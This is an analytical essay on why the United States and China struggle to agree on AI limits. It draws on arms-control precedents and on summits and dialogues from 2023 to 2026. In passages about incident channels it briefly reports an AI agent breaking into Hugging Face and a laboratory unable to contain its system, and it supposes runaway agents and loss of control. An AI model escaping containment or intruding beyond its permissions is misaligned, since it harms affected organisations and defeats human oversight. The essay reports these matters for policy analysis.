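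In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe nearly 4,000 political figures in the six official languages of the UN, then had the models rate how favourable each description was. A model that avoids a direct political question may still describe one politician as a reformer and another as an agitator, so this method can detect leanings that direct questions miss. Judgements of the same people differed between models from different regions, and between languages within the same model. American models also differed among themselves over progressive values.

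The last two results make it hard to speak of a single American or Chinese set of values in models. They also make any treaty on political neutrality harder to enforce, because testers would have to decide which language to test in and which politicians deserve praise.

In September 2025 the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Chinese official narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. The result agrees with Pan and Xu, but the test looked only for Chinese narratives. A Chinese institute could test for American ones instead, and would probably get the opposite ranking.

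Such differences matter to anyone who relies on a model for news or history. They do less to explain the lack of a safety agreement, because a model's answers about Taiwan have little to do with whether it will help someone grow a pathogen. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can also try to change its politics by retraining it. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek-R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the original avoided. A government that disliked an imported model's politics could do the same if it had the skills and the chips.

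### An obstacle or a cover?

Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, thinks that talk of a race against a hostile power mostly serves the interests of companies, which prefer freedom to accountability, and politicians, who prefer a simple story. As evidence he quotes OpenAI's warning, in a submission on American AI policy, about a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". OpenAI would benefit if this warning led to lighter regulation. But people can sincerely hold a belief that benefits them, so the quotation alone cannot show that values are a cover for self-interest.

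The Council of Europe talks are better evidence of the role interests play. The negotiators largely agreed about values, but interests still decided which companies and agencies the treaty would cover. The division at the UN in September also suggests this, as does Pax Silica, in which the United States works with the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy without competitive national elections.

Interests do not explain everything. The United States signed the European convention in September 2024 but refused to sign the Paris statement in February 2025, when its lead in AI was about the same. A new president had taken office in between, and the government's view of international institutions and of inclusion as a goal had changed with him. Biden's officials had already protected American companies from binding duties, so the change affected what the government would endorse more than what duties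 it would accept for its industry.

Differing values prevent China and the United States from agreeing on how AI should handle political content. China's leaders would not accept free criticism of the party in exchange for more chips, and the American constitution would stop a president from promising to suppress such criticism. Neither state could resolve this disagreement by offering the other something in return, but they can leave it out of agreements on other issues.

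Values hinder agreement on shared dangers less directly, by making it seem worse to lose to a rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, an American government sees a 10% risk of losing control of a superintelligence. If it thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be just as bad as losing control, it holds back only if it is more than 90% confident that China will too. If it thinks a Chinese superintelligence would be half as bad, the threshold falls to 80%. If it thinks it would be a tenth as bad, it holds back whatever China does.

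Officials in Beijing may likewise fear that the United States would use superintelligence to end the party's rule. To reduce this fear, each side would have to believe that the other would not use a lead in AI to impose its own system, but neither would have to change its values. Chinese initiatives and American speeches about sovereignty already contain that promise, but as with any relative-gains problem, a state that got far enough ahead could break it.

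## Did earlier technologies face the same obstacles?

The United States and the Soviet Union had opposed political systems, and each feared that the other would use a military lead to impose its system. They still limited their nuclear arsenals for decades. Other rivals have tried to limit warships, poison gas, biological weapons, mines and laser weapons, and exporting countries have tried to keep sensitive technology from their enemies.

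In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) compared attempts to limit weapons, from ancient bans on poisoned arrows to recent treaties. They count an attempt as successful only if it restrained what states built, deployed or used. In their account, states want a limit more when a weapon seems horrible or destabilising, and less when it is useful. To succeed, a limit also needs a clear line that armed forces can respect in practice and some way to see whether rivals respect it. It helps if few states have to agree.

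### Warships and missiles

In 1922 five naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty to stop a race in battleships and other large warships, the most powerful weapons of their day. Britain and the United States could each have five tons of these ships for every three tons allowed to Japan and 1.75 each to France and Italy. The treaty had no inspectors, perhaps because its members assumed they would notice a battleship under construction. It also left out smaller warships, which the five powers did not limit until 1930, after an earlier attempt failed.

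Japan resented its warship ratio, walked out of talks in 1935 and let the limits expire the next year, after 14 years in force. A freeze on frontier models would give China much the same grievance.

Nuclear weapons were even more valuable, so the nuclear powers have never agreed to abolish them. But the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers in 1972, banned a whole class of missiles in 1987 and agreed to reductions in 1991. The rules were complicated, but Scharre and Lamberth think they worked because only two states had to agree and because they covered what each side owned in peacetime rather than how it fought. At first each side checked the other with its own satellites, and later treaties added inspectors.

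The United States and the Soviet Union sometimes had to work together to develop ways of verifying compliance. In 1974 they agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough from a distance. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, scientists from each country measured an explosion at the other's test site. The treaty came into force in 1990. Bucknall and colleagues cite the experiment as joint technical work that helped arms control. They also note that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. The locks were simple enough to explain without revealing anything important about the weapons.

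These treaties began to fail as countries outside them became more important. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 because of North Korea and Iran. The ban on intermediate-range missiles ended in 2019 after Russian violations, and the United States and Russia had both complained that it did not bind China. New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026.

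The wider effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons has lasted better. Nine states have them, though many experts in the 1960s expected that 25 to 30 would within a few decades. Scharre and Lamberth attribute much of this to how hard the weapons are to build. Advanced chips are also hard to make in large numbers, so *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) applies the nuclear experience to AI development that needs very many of them.

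### Gas, germs, mines and lasers

In 1899 several states banned projectiles that spread poison gas. Germany got around the wording in 1915 by releasing gas from canisters. A 1925 protocol banned any use of gas in war. In the Second World War the major powers largely kept gas off the battlefield, mainly because each feared retaliation in kind, but Germany used it to murder people who could not retaliate.

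The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 went further by banning possession and sending inspectors. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have never signed it, and Israel has not ratified it. Syria joined in 2013 and used chemical weapons afterwards. Most states have complied, although gas has some military value. Even the threat of it forces an enemy to fight in masks.

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union joined, then secretly built up a huge weapons programme, partly inside Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and a Russian president admitted the truth only in 1992.

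Scharre and Lamberth call the Biological Weapons Convention "generally successful, with some exceptions", which seems generous because one of the exceptions was a superpower, the Soviet Union. The United States lost little by being deceived, because it had already given up its own biological weapons as not worth keeping and still had nuclear ones. It could lose far more if a rival secretly broke a cap on frontier AI. The Soviet case is a closer parallel to research on algorithms, which needs few people and little equipment, than to a training run that uses thousands of chips.

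The landmine ban shows that a treaty can achieve results without the main military powers. The 1980 rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) required armies to mark many minefields and keep mines away from civilians, but many armies ignored them. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in the ground in 68 countries. Only 14 states supported a ban when the CCW discussed one in 1995, so campaigners and supportive governments negotiated outside the CCW, and 122 states signed a ban in 1997. Members report on destroying their stockpiles, and by 2022 states had removed or destroyed more than 53 million mines.

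The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the Mine Ban Treaty, and Russia has laid mines in Ukraine. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states announced that they were leaving the treaty because they were worried about Russia. This only partly supports Singapore's warning about an autonomous weapons treaty without the main producers, because states have destroyed tens of millions of mines under the Mine Ban Treaty.

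Blinding lasers are the most encouraging precedent for autonomous weapons, because states banned them in 1995 before any army had fielded them. The United States, Russia and China joined the ban. The ban has no inspectors, but Scharre and Lamberth found no army that had fielded such a weapon, though many could build one. However, armies gave up little, because the ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently and still allows lasers that dazzle an enemy for a moment.

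Scharre and Lamberth recommend defining bans on new weapons by purpose, because such bans do not depend on guessing how the technology will develop. In September 2026, the CCW experts instead defined autonomous weapons by what they can do. They had some reason to, because autonomy has many purposes and states consider most of them legitimate. A ban on autonomous weapons designed to attack people would be closer to the laser ban, but it would require armies to give up much more than the laser ban did.

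### Rules that failed in wartime

The worst failures came from rules that allowed a weapon but restricted its use. Submarines, for example, were supposed to warn a merchant ship and make sure its crew was safe before sinking it. German submarines mostly did so at the start of the First World War. But they had to surface to give a warning, which made them easy targets, and Britain had armed its merchant ships and told them to fire on any submarine that seemed hostile. The rules broke down in that war and again in the Second World War, when the US Navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

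Britain and Germany also tried in 1940 to avoid bombing each other's civilians. On the night of 24 August, German crews lost their way and bombed central London. Britain bombed Berlin, Germany began the Blitz, and each side thought it was retaliating. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) lists submarines, bombing and gas among the cases where states wanted mutual restraint but could not maintain it in wartime.

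The economist Thomas Schelling explained why gas was easier to rule out than bombing. Both sides can recognize "no gas" as a limit without talking, while "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom. A rule requiring human control over AI raises similar questions, and armies would have to follow it when they were most tempted to let machines go faster. An AI system that hit the wrong target could also have the same effect as the lost bombers.

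### Keeping technology from an enemy

From 1950 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their exports to communist countries through CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a 1979 study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, doubted that the members had ever put their agreement in writing. CoCom's decisions had to be unanimous, and it had no power to enforce them.

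American aid at first kept CoCom's members united. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. By 1955 that trade was worth more than the aid. Members increasingly asked for exceptions and nearly always got them. In 1977 CoCom rejected only 31 of 1,087 requests. The United States objected to 30 of the 31, although its own exporters had made more than a third of the requests. French and German officials complained about American delays, and some French officials suspected commercial motives.

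Neutral Sweden and Switzerland made some of the same goods as CoCom's members but did not join, though they often cooperated informally. Members' companies also cheated. In the 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied equipment that could help the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. In *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, Wrubel used the case to argue for stronger controls. CoCom still lasted 44 years, and according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's own history, its members ended it only because the Cold War was over.

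American controls on strong encryption lasted about as long, but the government eventually backed down. Diffie and Landau explain in *September 11th Did Not Change Cryptography Policy* that the United States treated encryption as a munition. In 1992 it agreed to approve exports more easily if the secret key was no longer than 40 bits, which a personal computer could crack in about a month. If computers doubled in speed every 18 months, cracking it would have taken about a day by the end of the decade. The limit therefore became harsher for legitimate users every year, whereas a fixed compute cap would become looser.

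US export controls on encryption weakened it at home too, because American software companies made more than half their sales abroad and did not want to maintain two versions of a product. Online commerce then needed strong encryption, and foreign programmers could add it to open-source software. European governments also learned that American intelligence might be spying on their companies. The United States gave up most of the controls in 2000.

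Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that the controls on encryption failed, while Diffie and Landau credit them with forty years of success. Both descriptions fit, because the controls worked while encryption was almost entirely military and failed once businesses needed it and anyone could copy it. Open-weight models are in a similar position to encryption in 2000. Chips are more like the machine tools that CoCom controlled, because they are physical goods that can't be downloaded.

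A supplier's control over a technology can also encourage others to build their own. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal of its GPS satellites until 2000 and could still deny the service in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems, much as China is now building its own chip industry.

### The cases beside AI

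| Technology | Strategic value | How states check | Who stayed out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large warships, 1922 | Very high | Own observation | Germany, already limited by another treaty | Held for 14 years |
| US and Soviet nuclear arms, from 1972 | Very high | Satellites, later inspectors too | Other nuclear powers | Limits, then cuts; last treaty expired in 2026 |
| Chemical weapons, 1925 and 1993 | Moderate | Inspectors since 1997 | Egypt, North Korea, South Sudan; Israel has not ratified | Most states comply; Syria did not |
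| Biological weapons, 1972 | Low in American eyes | No inspections | A few states, including Israel | Secret Soviet programme |
| Blinding lasers, 1995 | Low | No inspections | None of the three largest military powers | No known use by armies |
| Antipersonnel mines, 1997 | Moderate; higher for states that fear invasion | Members' reports | United States, Russia, China | Large stockpiles destroyed; some members leaving |
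| CoCom goods, 1950–1994 | High | National licensing | Sweden, Switzerland and the targets | Lasted, with leaks and exceptions |
| Strong encryption, until 2000 | High | Export licences | Countries with weak or no controls | United States gave up most controls |
| Frontier models | Very high, also commercially | Methods for a high cap still immature | No cap to join | No agreement |
| Autonomous weapons | High for some armies | Software is very hard to check | United States, Russia and Turkey oppose binding rules | Talks until 2028 |
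| AI chips | Very high, also commercially | Licences and suppliers' records | China is the main target | Changing national controls |

Large training runs most resemble warships and missiles, which were valuable, easy to detect and held by few states. Autonomous weapons are more like landmines, because many states can make them and a state that fears invasion will want them. The export cases, CoCom and the encryption rules, offer little guidance on how to get a rival's agreement, because governments imposed both without seeking it.

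Scharre and Lamberth also found that whether an agreement was legally binding made little difference to its success. States broke treaties in both world wars, while exporting countries have kept to an informal arrangement on ingredients for chemical and biological weapons since 1985. But those countries had already agreed to give up the weapons. States that still want a weapon may need more than a rival's informal promise, though fear of retaliation will probably restrain them more than the law will.

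They think a ban on all military uses of AI would be as unworkable as a ban on military uses of industry would have been around 1900, but they are more hopeful about limits on particular uses. They were writing about military AI, though, and a cap on general-purpose models would also restrict products that civilians use every day.

### Is AI harder in every way?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, is much more pessimistic. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions:

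- strategic value
- how easily states can separate civilian from military uses
- verification
- damage to a developer's reputation
- barriers to entry
- available substitutes
- time to respond
- whether economic and military motives push the same way

AI comes out worst on all eight, and Dasdan concludes that governing it is harder than any arms control that has succeeded.

The paper is preliminary and has a single author, and several of its ratings are doubtful. It calls AI development unobservable because software is easy to hide, but a frontier training run also needs a large data centre. It rates biological weapons facilities as observable, but cites a study arguing that failed verification made the biological convention largely ineffective. It describes AI's entry barriers as low, but puts the cost of frontier development at hundreds of millions of dollars.

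The eight dimensions also overlap. Strategic value, civilian use and economic motives all partly measure AI's commercial value, so the same obstacle counts up to three times. Dasdan also cites the rapid growth of drone warfare in Ukraine despite years of international dialogue. But no treaty had limited the numbers of those drones, so their spread is weak evidence of whether a treaty would have held.

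Commercial interests are a real obstacle to limiting AI, even if they count as only one obstacle. Governments saved money when they stopped building battleships, but a cap on AI would reduce economic growth and tax revenue.

### Before or after a crisis?

Leicht argues in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that states will not agree on serious limits in advance. The naval race continued for years after the First World War, and the Washington treaty became possible only when Britain could no longer afford the race and the United States had little need for more ships. Leicht also cites the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, a narrow response to a danger that governments already understood.

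With AI, governments keep changing their minds about what the technology is for. Negotiators who start with talks on jobs or deepfakes may find, two years later, that their leaders care only about military power. Leicht therefore expects governments to make narrow deals in a hurry after something goes wrong, and wants experts to have short proposals ready that can be adopted separately.

Several other arms agreements also followed a war or a crisis. The ban on using gas came after its use in the First World War, and the first treaty limiting nuclear tests came less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. States have also agreed to limits early, as they did with blinding lasers and with nuclear weapons in space and on the seabed, but mostly when they gave up little.

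However, AI may leave no time to learn from a disaster. Dasdan points out that the only conclusive proof of a catastrophic risk may be the catastrophe itself. Leicht concedes that waiting until everyone understands AI could mean acting far too late. The first nuclear test limits came 18 years after Hiroshima, and the 1987 missile ban took seven years to negotiate. In his September 2026 warning, Amodei allowed only 6 to 12 months.

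A crisis can also make matters worse. The mistaken bombing of London ended restraint. After an AI disaster, each government might blame the other or conclude that it needed better AI quickly. Leicht cites the Treaty of Versailles as a warning, because politicians wrote it in anger after a war and ignored their experts. An expensive race or a contained accident is more likely to lead to agreement, because it frightens governments without giving either side a victory or an enemy to punish.

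Leicht is probably right that leaders will sign a deal after a crisis. But Harack and colleagues estimate that the methods for counting chips and checking training runs need about five years of work, so governments that want that option have to start well before the crisis.

### What a few cases cannot prove

The choice of cases can bias the answer. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reasons mainly from nuclear weapons, partly because they offer the longest record of rival superpowers successfully building trust and verification, though it acknowledges that no analogy fits AI perfectly. A reader who started with submarines would expect much less success. Even Scharre and Lamberth's long list consists mostly of weapons that someone tried to limit, and it omits those that rivals never discussed.

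The cases also influenced one another. The 2008 cluster munitions ban copied the landmine ban, and Cold War treaties made later ones easier, so ten successes may amount to only three or four independent pieces of evidence. With so few cases and so many possible causes, nobody can say how much each cause contributed. For example, states may have given up blinding lasers because of the treaty or because they never much wanted them.

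Hidden violations also distort the record. A historian writing in 1978 would probably have counted the biological weapons ban as a success, because violations of it were still secret. To estimate the odds of limiting AI, researchers would need a list of all the technologies that rivals feared in each other's hands, including those that nobody tried to limit. They would also have to judge each technology's military value from what officials thought at the time.

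## What have rivals agreed on, and why that?

Rival governments' AI agreements show what the United States and China will accept from each other, though the agreements are too recent to judge by their results. Both countries endorsed several international texts on AI between 2023 and 2025, and their presidents discussed AI at three summits in 2026.

### Three summits in 2026

The US and Chinese governments had tried AI talks once before, in Geneva in May 2024. Keaten and Chan report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* (2024) that the Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, while the Chinese complained about American restrictions.

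Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, while banks and other companies were rushing to fix software flaws that Anthropic's Mythos model had exposed. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to keep such models away from criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors, according to AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*. Chinese officials had at first dismissed Mythos as hype or a pretext for denying China access. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that they came to fear American companies would build powerful hacking tools, keep them from China and leave Chinese networks exposed.

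The White House's published results, *Fact Sheet* (2026), include 200 Boeing aircraft and access for American beef but do not mention AI. Avcioglu reports in *US can hold AI talks with China* (2026) that Bessent said the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead. In July, former American officials gave another reason to talk. They said Washington could learn about China's progress and vulnerabilities, as Chow describes in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). China can presumably use the talks to learn the same about the United States.

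The September meetings produced more. On the 20th, Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng negotiated for 12 hours in New York, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. They agreed on a formal dialogue and what Bessent called an "incident line". Next they would try to agree on the main dangers, and Bessent suggested uncontrollable AI agents and non-state groups with cyber or biological weapons.

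Both governments confirmed the dialogue and the channel at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) still called it artificial intelligence. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

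China called the dialogue an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). American officials put more emphasis on its limits. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not drift toward global governance, as Stan reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump ruled out "brakes" and did not want to share much. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Trump saw the American lead, which Bessent thought made talks possible, as a reason to keep them limited.

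On 10 November Bessent gave the fullest account of what the dialogue would cover. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and to alert each other to serious incidents. In the reported remarks, he did not mention the May plan to keep models from non-state actors, though people briefed on the preparations told Reuters that other talks would deal with misuse.

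Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they both thought at least minimal guardrails were a good thing but had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. China promised more cooperation on AI in its official summary, The Straits Times reports in *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent added the vague understanding about humans in military decisions a day later.

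Very little of this was running by early December, as far as the public record shows. The dialogue met in September, and Taiwan's United Daily News reported that a second session was planned for 27 November. Neither government is known to have published any results from it. The incident channel was not working in mid-November, when VOA reported that senior officials were still contacting each other directly, and there has been no public sign that it has opened since. There is also no public text of the protocol that Bessent announced in May.

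### Texts with more signatures

The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023 was the first text on AI safety that both the United States and China signed. In all, 28 countries and the European Union endorsed it. It states that many of AI's risks are international and that countries can best address them together. The signatories promised to identify shared risks and develop policies for them, but each could choose its own policies.

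In 2024 the United States and China each sponsored a resolution on AI, and the UN General Assembly adopted both without a vote. The American resolution, in March, encouraged safe and trustworthy AI for sustainable development. The Chinese one, in July, called for help for developing countries that lack the skills and equipment to benefit from AI. Each country supported the other's resolution. Both resolutions left out military AI, the area where the two governments worry most about a rival's progress.

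In August 2025 the Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly global dialogue on AI governance, again without a vote. The panel has 40 members and summarises research, but it is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Even so, in February 2026 the United States was one of only two governments to vote against the list of members.

France sought agreement among a smaller group. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to have outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Two weeks later, António Guterres asked all countries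 to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). His proposal goes much further than anything the United States and China have accepted.

### What the agreements have in common

| Agreement or proposal | Limits what AI can do? | Needs inspection? | Can a state back out? | Shared enemy |
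|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | No | No | Yes | Accidents and misuse |
| US-led UN resolution, 2024 | No | No | Yes | Unsafe AI in general |
| China-led UN resolution, 2024 | No | No | Yes | None; it concerns unequal access |
| UN panel and dialogue, 2025 | No | No | Yes | None; they are meant to spread knowledge |
| Protocol on non-state actors, announced May 2026 | Possibly, if it restricted the release of models | Possibly | Yes | Criminals and terrorists |
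| US-China dialogue, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | Uncontrolled agents, hackers, makers of biological weapons |
| US-China incident channel, September 2026 | No | No | Yes | Accidents and misunderstandings |
| Exchange of testing practices, planned November 2026 | No | No | Only partly, because nobody can take back knowledge | Accidents and misuse |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | No | Some outside testing | Yes | Serious incidents |
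| Shenzhen guardrails, November 2026 | Undefined | Undefined | Yes | Undefined |
| Guterres's framework, proposed November 2026 | Undefined | Probably, for independent oversight | Nothing to leave yet | AI risks in general |

The agreements that both the United States and China have clearly accepted neither limit what their models can do nor require inspectors, so each country can keep its secrets and its place in the AI race. A shared threat also makes agreement easier, because countering it can help both countries without giving either an advantage. For example, a warning might stop a runaway AI agent from shutting down hospitals in both countries.

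A dialogue is easier to agree on than a treaty because a president can start one alone, while an American treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which leaves Trump less room to deliver on promises that need congressional support. The option of backing out is a weaker explanation, because most arms treaties also let members withdraw, and the United States left the one on missile defences.

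States sometimes reject even undemanding agreements. The United States refused to sign the Paris summit statement of February 2025 and the A Coruña principles on military AI, neither of which limited what models could do. It also stayed out of the Paris Call. The Trump administration seems more willing to talk to China alone than to join a larger group, even when the group asks for about the same things. China's absence from the Paris Call is harder to explain, because China endorsed both the Bletchley Declaration and the 2025 Paris statement.

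Trying to stop a shared enemy can also bring rivals back into conflict. Neither government wants terrorists to have a model that can hack into power stations. But many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, so a serious rule against giving powerful models to terrorists would mostly affect those models. In return, China could ask for access to American models like Mythos, to find flaws in its own networks before criminals do. Paul Triolo, another contributor to DigiChina's forum, thinks Washington should at least consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for such defensive uses. But the same access might help China attack, and American officials would give up some of the lead they want to preserve.

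The incident channel has a smaller version of this problem. If it covers only attacks that cross into the other country, Washington might have had nothing to report when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, because the victim was not Chinese. If it covers any loss of control over a powerful model, Washington would have had to tell Beijing that a leading American laboratory could not contain its own system, and perhaps how the system got out. A government could also report a deliberate intrusion as an accident. That lie would be easier to catch if both governments agreed on which facts to report, such as which systems an agent reached and when its owner shut it down.

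### Four risks of working together

Governments that want to do more than talk have to decide which research they can share. Bucknall and colleagues weigh four risks: sharing could make AI more dangerous everywhere, help a rival, expose secrets or give a partner a chance to do harm. Even safety research can make AI more capable. For example, training models on human feedback makes them safer but also more useful. The secrets could include details of a country's infrastructure, because researchers need to know how it works to estimate how much damage AI hackers could do to it.

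Some researchers rank shared protocols, along with verification, as the easiest subjects for rivals to agree on. These protocols mostly cover what both sides already know, so agreeing on them reveals little. Examples include a common definition of an AI incident, standards for protecting a model's parameters from theft, and joint reviews of published research. Thirty countries, including the United States and China, worked on one such review in 2024, the interim version of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*.

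Protocols have a political risk. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies often use international standards to advance their own interests. For example, a rule that every developer must protect its parameters with a particular kind of chip would improve safety, but it would also greatly benefit the country that makes the chip.

Shared infrastructure is riskier because people can use it for other purposes. A computing cluster that two countries build for safety experiments could also be used to train a dangerous model. Tests have a subtler problem, since the techniques that reveal a model's full abilities may also improve it. Asking a model to think step by step, for example, raised its scores on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their products. Someone who wanted a model that could help make a weapon could also use a good test of that ability to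 measure their progress.

On this analysis, the incident channel is a sensible place to start, but exchanging testing practices could be safe or risky, depending on what officials share. If they compare rules on when a company must test and who sees the results, they are working on protocols. Abiri proposed something close to this in the Chinese outlet Caixin on 24 November: that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. If officials exchange the tests themselves, especially those for cyberattacks or biological weapons, they take on most of the risks above.

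Bucknall and colleagues consider only technical risks, but a subject that is technically safe to cooperate on can still be politically unworkable. They suggest tests for false or biased answers as a less sensitive area for cooperation than cyberattacks. Such tests would leak no military secrets, but the United States and China would have to agree on whether an answer about Tiananmen Square is false or biased. Tests for loss of control may be the better choice, even though they could reveal more, because both governments want the same result.

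### Do small agreements grow?

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*, want the two governments to get used to talking before an emergency. In their view, a modest dialogue teaches officials whom to call and what the other side means by its terms, and gives them something to build on when their leaders want more. A Chinese commentary from Fudan University (2026) is similarly hopeful, and credits the May summit with making the two countries' discussions of AI more pragmatic.

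Two cases give this some support. Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks in 2023, their officials met in Geneva in May 2024, and the presidents made their promise about nuclear weapons that November. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in June and signed the first treaty limiting nuclear tests in August. But the order of events is weak evidence of cause. Negotiators had been working on a test ban since 1958, and the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments into wanting the hotline and the treaty.

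Small agreements might also build trust, but the ones that rivals accept most easily build little of it. Suppose, as in the earlier trust dilemma, that Washington thinks there is a 40% chance that Beijing is trustworthy and would risk restraint only if that chance were above 50%. Washington sends an alert about an AI incident, and Beijing replies helpfully. A trustworthy government would reply this way 95% of the time, but an untrustworthy one might do so 90% of the time because it gives up almost nothing by replying. Washington's estimate should therefore rise only to about 41%, and it would take eight such replies to pass 50%, even if each were independent evidence.

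Suppose Beijing instead reports an embarrassing failure of its own, which an untrustworthy government would do only 30% of the time. That one report should raise the estimated chance that it is trustworthy to 68%. The incident channel could therefore build trust, but only if the two governments use it to report incidents they would rather keep quiet about. Exchanges of views about risks and benefits will build little trust, however many rounds there are.

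The less hopeful view is that small agreements replace larger ones. A government under pressure to limit AI can point to its dialogue and say it is dealing with the problem. Diplomats also have limited time, and Bessent and He negotiate about tariffs and rare earths as well as AI. A small agreement may have replaced a larger one to some extent in September, when voters and company leaders were calling for action and the summit produced a channel without defining what counts as an incident.

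I don't think the dialogue replaced a cap, though, because Trump had refused to slow down a week before Bessent and He agreed to the dialogue. Without the dialogue, there would most likely have been no cap either. To show that a smaller agreement displaced a larger one, a critic would need to find a government that was ready to accept the larger one and then settled for less. No such case is known among the US-China agreements.

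The argument is stronger for the United Nations. Kratsios supports talks with China partly on condition that they do not lead to global rules, and the United States has turned against UN work on AI that it once led. If the United States and China settle matters between themselves, they have less need for a process that gives countries such as Pakistan or Brazil a say. A deal between the two might still be the quicker way to a cap, which depends on them more than on anyone else. But it would do little for countries that want access to AI as well as protection from it.

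So far the small agreements have neither grown much nor clearly replaced anything, and some have lapsed. Reports call the September 2026 session the first AI dialogue between the two countries, so a change of president was enough for the earlier Geneva talks to be disregarded. The new dialogue also depends on calm trade relations, because officials prepare it within the two countries' trade consultations, according to United Daily News. Their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
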